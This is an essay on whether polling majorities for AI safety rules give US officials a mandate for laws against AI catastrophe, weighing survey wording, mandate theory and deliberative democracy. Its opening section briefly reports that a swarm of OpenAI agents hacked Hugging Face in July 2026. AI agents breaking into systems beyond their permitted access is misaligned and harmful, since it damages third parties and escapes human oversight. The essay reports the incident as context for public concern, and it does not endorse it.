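# Whether public support for AI safety rules gives a mandate for policy against catastrophic risk

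## The polls, the policies and the claim of a mandate

Large majorities of Americans favour regulating artificial intelligence (AI). In surveys throughout 2025 and 2026, they said that AI companies should meet safety standards and that outside experts should test the most powerful systems, even if this slowed progress. During the same period, Congress and several state legislatures took up laws with the narrower aim of keeping AI from causing deaths or damage on a very large scale. Supporters of these laws cite the surveys, and since November 2026 the midterm elections, as evidence that the public has given officials a mandate, or authority, to enact them.

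The large majorities in favor of AI safety rules are weaker evidence of a mandate for laws against AI catastrophe than their size suggests. Most survey questions concern safety in general. Respondents have many worries about AI, including its effects on work and electricity bills, and few count AI among the issues that matter most to them. Someone can want strict standards for AI companies and have no opinion on whether AI might one day escape human control.

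### Laws against catastrophe and other AI rules

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or of damage on a very large scale. People might cause such harm by misusing AI, for example to design a biological weapon or disable a power grid, or an AI system might cause it by acting on its own. Fears about AI acting on its own centre on loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system. Until recently, there were few real examples to support these fears outside fiction and laboratory tests. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) belonging to the developer OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was nowhere near a catastrophe, but according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), it and other breaches increased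 fears of one and led Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, to promise to slow work on the most advanced models.

A catastrophic-risk policy is a law or rule meant mainly to reduce catastrophic risk, including loss of control. Such policies usually apply only to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because dangerous new abilities are likely to appear in them first. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, the Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) mentions three state laws of this type: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law requiring annual independent safety audits of companies that build frontier models.

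Most other AI regulation deals with harms that have already happened to people who can describe them. Privacy rules address the harm to people whose data has leaked, rules on children's use of chatbots answer complaints from parents, and retraining schemes help workers who have already lost their jobs. Legislators can watch how such rules perform and amend them. An AI catastrophe has never occurred, and if one did, there might be little chance to amend anything. A rule to prevent one therefore has to take effect early, usually before a company releases a model, and it depends on what specialists think a model could do in circumstances that nobody has yet seen. If the rule works, no catastrophe happens, so voters cannot easily tell whether it was needed. Officials have less reason to hope that voters will come to like the results, as they might with a children's privacy law, and must establish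 their public authority mostly in advance, which is one reason polls matter so much in this debate.

The same rule often addresses both catastrophic risk and harm to individuals. An evaluator who examines a model before release can check whether it gives useful help with a bioweapon and whether it encourages a distressed teenager to harm himself. A measure is a rule that people can support or oppose, such as mandatory testing before release, and a ground is a person's reason for supporting it, such as jobs, child safety or human survival. Polls record support for measures much better than they record grounds.

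### What Americans told pollsters

The largest majority for a measure with an explicit trade-off appears in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late September, Quinnipiac asked adults whether they would support requiring companies that develop AI systems to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. 86% said they would, and 9% were opposed. Asked how important it was for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, 74% answered "very" and 17% "somewhat". Given four descriptions of how American AI companies should pace development, 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

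Quinnipiac also asked about the fear behind catastrophic-risk policy. Some 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat" concerned), although they worried more about people doing harm with AI than about autonomous agents doing it. These results are in some tension with a deal President Trump had announced the day before, under which the industry would police itself through voluntary measures in place of new federal rules. But 69% of respondents also thought it important to stay ahead of China, which was the president's main reason for the deal, and as Claims Journal pointed out, it is unclear how they would rank that aim against safety. The tradeoff in Quinnipiac's question was slower development, which is milder than losing a race.

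Unlike Quinnipiac, the AI Policy Institute has an obvious stake in the answers to its polls. In a statement appended to *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, the institute says that Daniel Colson founded it to advocate for oversight that would reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and that part of its mission is to "pressure lawmakers to take action". That is a reason to read the wording of its questions, but not to discard its figures. The institute publishes the full wording, which many pollsters' clients do not, and its results point in the same direction as those of pollsters with no cause to promote.

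The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of likely voters. Its central questions were forced choices between two options, though respondents could also answer "not sure". Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When the choice was between the ban and no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. The institute interprets that preference as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". This seems right, and it fits what other pollsters found. Future of Life Institute (2025), another organisation that favours caution, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its safety is proven, while nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily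 regulated development. The main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most of them worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full text of the question behind the 78%. Voters who chose standards were choosing guardrails against "extreme risks", such as AI that helps someone to create bioweapons or AI that evades human control. That comes close to a definition of catastrophic-risk policy, which Quinnipiac's phrase "independent safety standards" does not. But the 78% is less impressive because the rival option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users and none with the makers of the models. The question also contained no argument against standards, whether about cost, delay or China, although the institute describes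 most of its policy items as pairing each option with the strongest objection to it.

Other items in the survey did include the objections. The institute told voters about a bill that would require safety tests before the most powerful systems were released, and added that opponents expected it to slow innovation and give the government too much control over AI. Voters still supported it by 71% to 13%. They also supported a formal safety review before release by 65% to 19%, and having government experts test models for national-security dangers by 59% to 23%. The 71% is probably a better guide than the 78% to how a real law would fare once companies began to campaign against it.

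The survey also asked voters whether they agreed with three statements. In the institute's most direct evidence on loss of control, 84% agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful, and that Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed. Because this statement combines a factual claim with a demand, voters who doubted the claim but thought Congress might as well look into it could not answer the two parts separately. Similar shares agreed with the other two statements, with 86% backing a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems and 82% agreeing that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

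A mandate from the public as a whole needs support in both parties, and there is good evidence of that support. In the institute's survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose standards over no regulation. The institute does overstate Republican support in places. One of its chart headings says that every oversight measure it tested has more than 65% support among Republicans, but in its own tables the figure is 62% for required over voluntary review and 61% for government-led over company-led standards, which are still comfortable majorities. The widest split in the survey was by age, with only half of voters under 35 preferring required review to a voluntary process, compared with 65% of voters overall.

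The general picture is also available from a pollster that is not an advocacy group. AP-NORC, a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, draws its respondents at random from the population, which makes for a stronger sample than the institute's online volunteers. In its *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The parties differed more about this than about particular measures, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answering "too fast". AP-NORC also asked about the government's aims. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under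 human control. About as many said the same of protecting the country's workforce, but only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

These answers are about aims, and a person can hold an aim without favouring any particular way of pursuing it. The result is still some evidence of what the public wants, because AP-NORC has no known interest in AI regulation and its respondents placed human control level with jobs, the issue that usually dominates public discussion of AI.

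A year earlier, Vigers and Lall reported in Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (2025) that 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. Gallup's partner in the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned mainly with American competitiveness in technology, so any bias from sponsorship should have favored speed. Most respondents (79%) also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% named independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. But "safety and data security" is so broad that someone who cares only about stolen passwords could give the same answer as someone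 who fears extinction, and Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

Of these pollsters, Verasight came closest to asking about the mechanisms of catastrophic-risk policy. Its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a self-funded June survey. Each question concerned AI companies' "most powerful" systems or the government's power over the release of a system. Public disclosure of safety-test results and independent review before deployment each had the support of 89% of adults, and more than half of all respondents supported each measure "strongly". Eighty percent supported federal authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk. The nine-point drop is small, considering how much more power the government would gain.

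Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which includes the complete questionnaire, required respondents to support or oppose these measures, with no option to say they were unsure. Many people expressed uncertainty when other questions allowed it. Asked whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in disputes over safety, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a model, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The nine in ten who want independent review therefore include many people who have not thought much about who should act on the reviewers' findings. Respondents were also more likely to think that regulations proposed by the industry were mainly for the companies' benefit (43%) than mainly for the public's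 protection (9%).

Blunter questions produce smaller majorities. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans surveyed in early 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI, again with majorities in both parties. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI "strictly regulated". It also reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation, which suggests that the demand for rules does not simply follow partisan shifts in confidence.

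The direct evidence on liability, the rule that a company must pay for harm its systems cause, comes from an earlier poll. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 73% of voters favoured holding AI companies liable for harms from the technology they create. The closest evidence in the institute's 2026 survey is support for an option that put all responsibility on users, which won 8% against standards and 17% against a ban. That option also ruled out any new regulation of AI systems, so it is unclear how many voters rejected it because of where it placed the blame.

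Support is weakest for international measures. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about shared international safety standards and included the supporters' argument that dangers such as bioweapons and loss of control cross borders. Voters supported the standards by 55% to 26%, with 49% support among Republicans. On the broader question of whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, Fox News (2026) found voters almost evenly divided, at 51% to 49%. Many specialists think some international agreement is necessary to control the most dangerous systems, so this weaker support limits the policies that American opinion can justify.

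The main results, with the size and date of each survey, are as follows.

| Survey | Fielded | Respondents (margin of error) | Measure or aim | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if development slows | 80% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters (±4.2 points) | Mandatory standards over no regulation | 78% | 8% |
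| | | | Mandatory standards over a temporary ban | 66% | 21% |
| | | | Required safety tests before release, objections stated | 71% | 13% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 adults (±2.8) | Independent review before deployment | 89% | 11% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults (±3.5) | Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | 9% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults (±2.9) | Government should keep AI under human control (extremely or very important) | about 80% | |

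### From public opinion to a mandate

Trahan's article of 1 December 2026 is a good example of how a politician uses public opinion to argue for a law against catastrophe. She writes that on election day, voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI, and chose limits in all but one case. She adds that voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers were a major factor in their choice for Congress. She therefore finds it "obvious" that candidates who promised rules on AI won. Democrats now have majorities in both houses and must decide how to use them.

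Her first proposal is that Congress should turn "the emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk into law". It would do this through the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in the summer with the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte. She is now revising the bill so that the government could, among other things, pause a model if its developer had failed to deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

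People vote against data centers for many reasons, so their votes don't by themselves show support for pausing AI models. Claims Journal attributes the backlash largely to a surge in electricity prices.

Some evidence supports the link that Trahan needs. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning new data centers in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific regulation, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centers whose AI systems were subject to guardrails, support for an identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails. So for about a fifth of voters, opposition to a data center depended at least partly on how the government would regulate the AI inside it. But the guardrails in the question could include transparency rules and retraining for workers as well as protections against extreme risks, and it is unclear from the survey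 which of these changed people's minds.

Trahan's argument is stronger on a more generous reading. She does not claim that anyone voted on data centers out of fear of catastrophe, and the consensus she mentions could well be one among lawmakers. She says the public expects Congress "to do more than merely prevent an AI-induced disaster". People also want to know who is responsible when an AI agent hurts them, and whether their job will exist in five years. On this reading, preventing disaster is the least that voters expect. A person who wants the government to make AI safe presumably does want it to prevent the worst outcomes too. But the polls are better evidence that voters want disaster prevented than that they support a particular way to prevent it.

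The polls give her little reason to read the result as trust in her party. In the AP-NORC survey, taken about six weeks before the election, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

Advocates outside government make the same inference in more demanding terms. The AI Policy Institute argues that if politicians want to represent Americans effectively, "they must act aggressively to regulate AI's next phases of development". Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports that voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 6%. In its statement of aims, however, the institute acknowledges that much of the public discussion has been about jobs, and says it will instead concentrate on policies to prevent catastrophe and extinction. It also says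 it will "both gauge and shape public opinion". Campaigners of every kind legitimately try to change minds, but this aim suggests that the institute doubted the public would arrive at these priorities unaided.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Trahan nor the institute lays out the reasoning step by step. To get from the polls to a mandate, they need at least the following premises.

1. Majorities of the public say that they support measures to make AI safer.
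2. Their answers express settled preferences.
3. Support for a measure counts towards a mandate even when it comes from people who rank other issues higher.
4. Support for a measure counts towards a mandate whatever its ground.
5. Catastrophic-risk policy is one of the measures that these majorities support.

Therefore, officials have a mandate for catastrophic-risk policy.

It is hard to dispute that majorities say they support AI safety measures. Polls by Gallup, AP-NORC and advocacy groups all found this, despite their different sponsors, methods and questions. The other premises in the argument for a mandate are less secure, each for a different reason.

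The argument requires settled preferences, because an answer that people make up when a pollster asks, and would change a week later, can hardly authorise a law. The steady majorities across many surveys suggest that preferences are settled. The evidence against this is that voters pick a side when a survey makes them choose but admit to knowing little when it gives them that option, and that support differs by nearly twenty points between the institute's most and least popular forms of oversight.

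People can also hold a settled preference and care little about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll in which 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI likely and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Political scientists call the importance people give to an issue its salience. Defenders of the mandate have to explain why low-salience support should bind, or even guide, officials with limited time and money. Opponents have to explain why it should not, given that governments routinely regulate bridges and medicines without waiting for voters to rank them as top issues.

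Catastrophic-risk policy differs most from ordinary regulation on the premise about grounds. Suppose one voter wants independent testing because she fears for her children, a second because he distrusts large companies, and a third because he thinks AI could kill everyone. A larger sample would not settle whether the first two have authorised a law designed around the third voter's fear, because that depends on what people authorise when they support a measure.

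The best evidence that the majorities support catastrophic-risk policy itself comes from the institute's question about guardrails against bioweapons and loss of control and from Verasight's questions about the most powerful systems. Most other polls ask about something broader. A respondent who wants "independent safety standards" may or may not want the government to be able to pause a model, and lawmakers will have to decide such questions.

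The conclusion can be read in several ways, because "mandate" can mean anything from permission to act to an order to put the policy ahead of others. Every reading assumes that majority support can give a policy some authority. How secure the other premises must be depends on the reading. Low salience, for example, is a serious problem for the claim that the public wants catastrophic-risk policy put first, but much less of a problem for the claim that the public would not object.

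## What a mandate is and whether safety policy needs one

American politicians claim a mandate, or authority from the public, after almost every election. According to The Monkey Cage's *Does Obama Have a “Mandate”?* (2008), news outlets published 204 stories containing the words "Obama", "election" and "mandate" in the weeks after Barack Obama first won the presidency. People often use the word to mean that voters endorsed the winner's proposals by electing him.

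A mandate differs from popularity because it is a claim about what officials may or must do as a result of what people like. It also differs from legal authority, which comes from constitutional procedure and does not depend on opinion. John F. Kennedy won less than half of the popular vote in 1960 and still had every power of the presidency. A mandate gives a policy legitimacy, which gives the government the right to impose it, but does not make the policy a good one. A large majority might want safety tests that turn out to catch nothing, and specialists might be correct about a danger that the public ignores.

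### Permission, instruction and priority

Claims of a mandate vary widely in strength. Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would require AI companies to let independent evaluators test their most powerful models before release.

In the weakest sense, a mandate for this bill is permission. Public support removes the objection, which opponents might raise, that a small circle of worried specialists is imposing its fears on everyone else. Permission takes fairly little evidence to establish. Most people need only find the tests acceptable once they know roughly what the bill would do and what it might cost, and how often they think about AI matters little. Permission also doesn't oblige officials to support the bill, so a senator who considers the tests useless can vote against it without wronging anyone.

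If the mandate is an instruction, the public has asked for the tests, and officials who do not require them have failed the public. The senator owes her constituents her vote, or at least a good explanation for withholding it. Because an instruction restricts what officials may decide, it needs better evidence. That evidence should show that people want this particular measure, would still want it after hearing the case against it, and would mind if the bill were defeated.

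Even an instruction leaves open when Congress should act. Congress has limited time to debate bills, and the government could spend an evaluator's salary on a nurse instead. A mandate in the sense of priority means the public wants the tests put ahead of other uses of money, time and political effort. Only comparing the tests with those other uses can establish this. If 90% of people support the tests but most of them would rather Congress spent the spring on health costs, the bill has no mandate in this sense.

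Giving a policy priority implies an instruction to adopt it, and an instruction implies permission, but the public can permit a policy without instructing politicians to adopt it, or instruct them to adopt it without giving it priority. The AI Policy Institute claims an instruction when it says politicians "must act aggressively", while most of its polling is evidence of permission.

### Delegates, trustees and manifestos

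Political theorists have long disagreed about whether voters can instruct their representatives. On the delegate view, a representative should do what her constituents want, while on the trustee view, they elected her for her judgement and she should use it, even against their wishes. The best-known trustee is Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would not sacrifice his judgement to their opinion. Robert Dahl's *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (1988) mentions both Burke and an argument, suggested by Hanna Pitkin, that representatives under instructions could not make the compromises that legislation usually requires. A bill on AI testing would need many compromises, for example over which models it covers and who chooses the evaluators, and few voters have a view on these questions.

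A trustee needs at most the public's permission. The trustee view is attractive for AI catastrophe because the relevant knowledge is technical and few voters have time to acquire it. But supporters of AI regulation should be wary of this view, because it also lets a trustee who thinks the danger is exaggerated ignore an 86% majority for safety standards.

Another theory gives the main role to parties. Each party publishes a programme, voters choose the one they prefer, and the winner gains the authority to carry it out. British practice partly reflects this theory. Under the Salisbury convention, which dates from 1945, the unelected House of Lords does not vote down a bill that the government promised in its manifesto. In the United States, people more often speak of a president's mandate than a party's.

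Dahl takes his statement of the American theory from Stanley Kelley's *Interpreting Elections* (1983). According to this theory, elections carry messages about policy, and some of these messages are commands. To count as a command, a message must reflect stable views that more than a bare majority of voters share. Under the theory, governments also should not make major changes that voters have had no chance to consider in an election, except in emergencies. The emergency exception fits a war or a bank run, when nobody could sensibly wait for an election, better than it fits the risk of AI catastrophe. Warnings about that risk were public well before the elections of 2024 and 2026, so candidates had time to put the question to voters, though people who expect AI to escape human control soon may think the exception already applies.

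### What a vote reveals

Dahl, who developed this lecture into the article "Myth of the Presidential Mandate" (1990), accepts that an election gives the winner legal authority and shows which candidate the largest group of voters preferred. Proponents of the mandate theory also claim that a clear majority preferred the winner because of his policies and wants him to pursue them. They conclude that the president's policies should prevail when Congress disagrees with him. But a vote does not show why the voter chose that candidate, so the election result alone does not support this conclusion.

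An election result can be very misleading about voters' views on individual issues. For example, five voters might choose between party X and party Y, which disagree about taxes, health care and AI testing. Each votes for the party she agrees with on more issues.

| Voter | Taxes | Health care | AI testing | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | X | X | Y | X |
| Ben | X | Y | X | X |
| Carla | Y | X | X | X |
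| Dev | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Ella | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y | Y | Y | X |

In an election with five voters, party X can win by three votes to two even though, on each issue, three of the five prefer party Y's position. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. Real elections rarely turn out this way, but the example proves that a party can win without majority support for anything in its programme.

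Even a landslide does not show that voters chose the winner for his policies. Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972 won by very large margins, and large majorities of the voters who cared about the issues supported some of their main policies. Yet in the surveys that Kelley analysed, at most 21% of respondents mentioned any one of these policies as a reason to like the candidate or his party. When Ronald Reagan won 50.9% of the vote in 1980, his running mate announced a mandate for goals including peace and prosperity, but Kelley found that a substantial proportion of Reagan's voters were more interested in voting against Jimmy Carter.

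Dahl thinks an election gives presidents and members of Congress alike the authority, right and opportunity to try to get a policy adopted by constitutional means. Any of them may argue that a policy is in the public interest and that most citizens support it, but none has a special right to say what the election meant. By this standard, Trahan may promote her bill and quote polls in its favour. She would go too far if she treated the midterms as settling the matter, and so would President Trump if he cited his own election as a reason to veto the bill.

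### Perceived mandates and broken promises

Politicians act on mandates whether or not voters meant to give them. In *Comparing Competing Theories on the Causes of Mandate Perceptions*, Grossback, Peterson and Stimson (2005) studied how members of Congress behaved after each election since 1960, rather than what voters intended. They classified votes in Congress as liberal or conservative and calculated each member's usual balance between the two over the first year of a session. They counted a member as reacting to a mandate if the member started the session voting much further toward the winning side than usual.

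They used this measure to compare two explanations. Patricia Conley's is that members of Congress give way to a president who claims a mandate because they fear his popularity. Their own explanation is that members respond to signs that public opinion has changed, particularly when an election surprises them. Their explanation did better. It also explains why a landslide may have little effect. Everyone already knew in 1972 that Nixon was more popular than his opponent, so his victory gave members little new information.

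Grossback and colleagues treat 1980 as a mandate election, while Dahl cites it as a clear case of an election without one. Both can be right, because members of Congress saw Reagan's victory as a sign that the country had turned conservative and voted accordingly. Earlier research by Stimson, however, found that the electorate moved significantly to the left during Reagan's first term. If lawmakers believe that the 2026 midterms were a vote for AI rules, that belief could be enough to get a law through Congress. The belief would explain why the law passed but would not justify it, since lawmakers can misread the public.

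Some governments win office on one policy and enact the opposite. The political scientist Susan Stokes studied such reversals by Latin American presidents of the 1980s and 1990s in *Mandates and Democracy* (2001). In Peru in 1990, Alberto Fujimori campaigned against his rival's plan for drastic market reforms, but introduced such reforms himself within weeks of winning. Stokes argues that some of these presidents sincerely believed the unpopular policy would leave voters better off. A government that breaks its promises for this reason may still be representing its voters, who can judge the results later. Peruvians re-elected Fujimori in 1995, after inflation had collapsed, although by then he had also shut down Congress for a time.

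This defence depends on results that voters can see. Voters notice falling inflation when they shop, but they would see nothing happen if a law prevented an AI catastrophe. A government that surprised them with such a law would therefore also have to ask them to trust that it had worked.

### What polls add to elections

Kelley's solution to the ambiguity of elections was to supplement them with surveys of what voters think about policies. A poll can ask about AI testing separately from taxes and health care, mention the costs, ask people for their reasons and include those who did not vote. It can also do so before lawmakers decide. For a long time, careful analysis of elections arrived too late to check politicians' claims about them. Dahl notes that the first extended survey study of a presidential election covered the 1940 contest and appeared in 1948.

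A poll does not authorise anyone to act. Respondents know their answers will have no direct effect, and the pollster chooses the questions. Before an election, opponents of a proposal have months to attack it in public. The election then gives the winners power, which voters can take back at the next one.

Election results and polls are therefore strongest as evidence when combined. If candidates campaigned openly on tests before release and won, and polls found that most voters wanted those tests, much of Dahl's objection would disappear. A referendum provides similar evidence in one step, because voters decide a single question and the result has legal effect. But the United States has no national referendum, and the local votes on data centers were about a different question.

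### Whether protection against disaster needs a mandate

Safety policy may not need a mandate. Governments inspect nuclear reactors and stockpile vaccines, and hardly anyone asks whether they have a mandate for it. On this view, a law to prevent AI catastrophe is legitimate if elected legislators pass it by lawful procedure and voters can replace them afterwards. Protecting people from violent death is also one of the oldest reasons for having a state, so guarding against disaster is already part of a government's job.

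European human rights law includes a duty to protect people's lives. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living next to it. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. The duty arose from what officials knew or should have known, and did not depend on public opinion. But the US Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the state generally has no constitutional duty to protect people from private violence. In the United States, the argument for a duty to protect people from AI is therefore mainly moral and political.

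In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley defend preventive policy with the methods that American agencies already use for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they put the average American's risk of dying in such an event within a decade at about 1%. They consider a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If it reduced the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, and discounting steeply because the benefit comes later, they calculate that this reduction in risk is worth $646 billion.

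The method has a democratic element, since the value of a life comes from what citizens are willing to pay to reduce their own risks. Shulman and Thornley call the resulting policy "democratically acceptable", meaning that a democratic government could adopt and keep it. They contrast it with a policy that treats the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad. Such a policy could justify deep cuts to pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and most citizens would reject it. Shulman and Thornley do not suggest that the public is demanding their precautions, and they expect calls for such measures to win little favour while so few people know about the risks. Their argument is thus for acting on permission, or on something weaker, such as the expectation that people will not object.

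The cost-benefit argument works better for pandemics than for AI. Outbreaks about as bad as COVID-19 have occurred roughly once a century, and preventing them is enough to justify the package's pandemic measures without forecasting unprecedented events. Shulman and Thornley describe their estimates for AI as the most speculative. The reduction in risk they assume is also a judgement. They think half a percentage point is more likely than a tenth, but at 0.06 points the benefits would fall slightly short of the costs on their most cautious assumptions. The package also includes at most $10 billion for AI, all of it for research and governance work. It doesn't require models to be tested or allow their release to be blocked, and the calculation excludes what such rules would cost companies and their customers.

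The prospect of the next election protects citizens better against too much caution than against too little, at least where Congress can repeal the rule. If safety tests delay a useful product, its customers will notice, and they can blame the legislators who required the tests. If the tests are too weak, nobody may notice until a catastrophe happens.

### The case for asking the public first

Cremer and Kemp (2021) take a more demanding view in *Democratising Risk*. Both then worked at university institutes that study existential risk, which covers human extinction and, on most definitions, other permanent losses of humanity's potential. They argue that their field should submit its policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies, in which ordinary citizens discuss a question at length, and then wait for approval from a wider group of citizens.

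Part of Cremer and Kemp's argument is that a specialist who recommends a policy because it reduces existential risk may be relying on an idea of the good future that the public does not share. Under the field's most influential definition, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology is an existential catastrophe, and few people would agree. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual view can still be correct, and that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction. Their objection about values has little force against an AI law to prevent mass death, because such a law does not depend on any theory of humanity's long-term potential.

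Cremer and Kemp also argue that trying to prevent catastrophe carries its own risks. Fear of disaster has often helped governments escape democratic control. In the United States, the threat of nuclear war led to extreme secrecy and gave the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. They worry most about proposals such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation. They think ordinary citizens would be unlikely to accept the most extreme measures and could limit their use.

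None of this is an argument against regulating AI. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly, and they give evidence that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. Their reasoning also applies to AI companies. Building an AI system that people may be unable to control is hard to reverse and depends on contested forecasts, and no electorate has approved it. Anyone who says a pause needs public authority should explain why companies don't need the same authority to build such systems.

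The paper drew many replies on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. A commenter called Rubi, replying to Cremer's post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), objected that the paper did not mention how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. They would lose everything if humanity died out, and they cannot attend an assembly. Another commenter considered direct democracy a very bad way to run anything that needs to get things done. Cremer replied to Rubi that the paper was meant to identify open questions in the field and could not address every counterargument, but she did not respond to the point about future generations.

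Rubi's objection is good, but it applies equally to parliaments, and people alive today have strong reasons of their own to prevent a catastrophe. The complaint about direct democracy is less fair, because an assembly that hears evidence and deliberates is very different from a series of snap referendums. Such an assembly is slow, though, and a model that worried people when the assembly first met could be obsolete by the time the assembly reported.

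Another danger is asking citizens to do the work of specialists. Climate scientists are also unrepresentative of humanity, but few people would want a citizens' assembly to replace them. In their work on extreme climate change, Kemp, Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by having assessments of catastrophic risk feed into open democratic deliberation. For AI, specialists would estimate what a model could do and how well a test would detect it, while citizens or their representatives would decide how much delay the protection is worth.

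### What each kind of policy needs

In *Technocracy vs populism*, freedomandutility (2021) asks whether the balance between expert and public judgement should change when uncertainty is very high or when experts and the public disagree widely. It probably should, and it should also depend on a policy's cost and how hard the policy is to reverse.

Public funding for safety research and a duty on companies to report dangerous incidents are among the least demanding safety policies. They cost most people almost nothing, and a later Congress could easily end them. Like vaccine stockpiles, they need only to be adopted lawfully and don't require a mandate in any of the three senses.

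A law that requires testing before release needs the public's permission. It imposes delays because of dangers that are mostly still forecasts, so it is reasonable to ask whether the public accepts those delays. Legislators don't need to prove that anyone demanded the tests, since they can revise them as they learn more. The same applies to a power to block a particular model, provided that the law specifies the grounds, limits the duration and lets the company appeal to a court.

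A halt of several years to all frontier development would need an instruction. It might deprive people of medical treatments and income, and rival countries could use the time to get ahead. Because everyone would have to bear such losses on the basis of a disputed forecast, the public should have asked for the halt knowing what it might lose, and it is not enough that most people would tolerate it. An election in which candidates campaigned openly on the question could provide evidence that the public had done so, and a deliberative assembly could add to that evidence. In a specific and immediate danger, Kelley's emergency exception would justify a short halt without an instruction, but officials would need fresh authority to extend it.

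A policy needs the public to treat it as a priority only if it would take large amounts of money or political attention away from things people value more. The sweeping cuts that Shulman and Thornley reject would need this, but an ordinary testing law would not.

Even an overwhelming majority could not by itself justify mass surveillance or open-ended emergency powers. A mandate is authority that the public can withdraw, and a government with such powers could prevent that.

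## Whether the stated support is a settled preference

The argument for a mandate depends on poll majorities expressing settled preferences. A preference is settled if the person would give much the same answer a month later, to a fair question worded differently, and after hearing the case against it. Americans' general wish for AI regulation meets this standard well. Their support for particular rules meets it less well, and the exact percentages meet it poorly.

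### Answers without opinions

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third of them gave a view on whether to repeal it.

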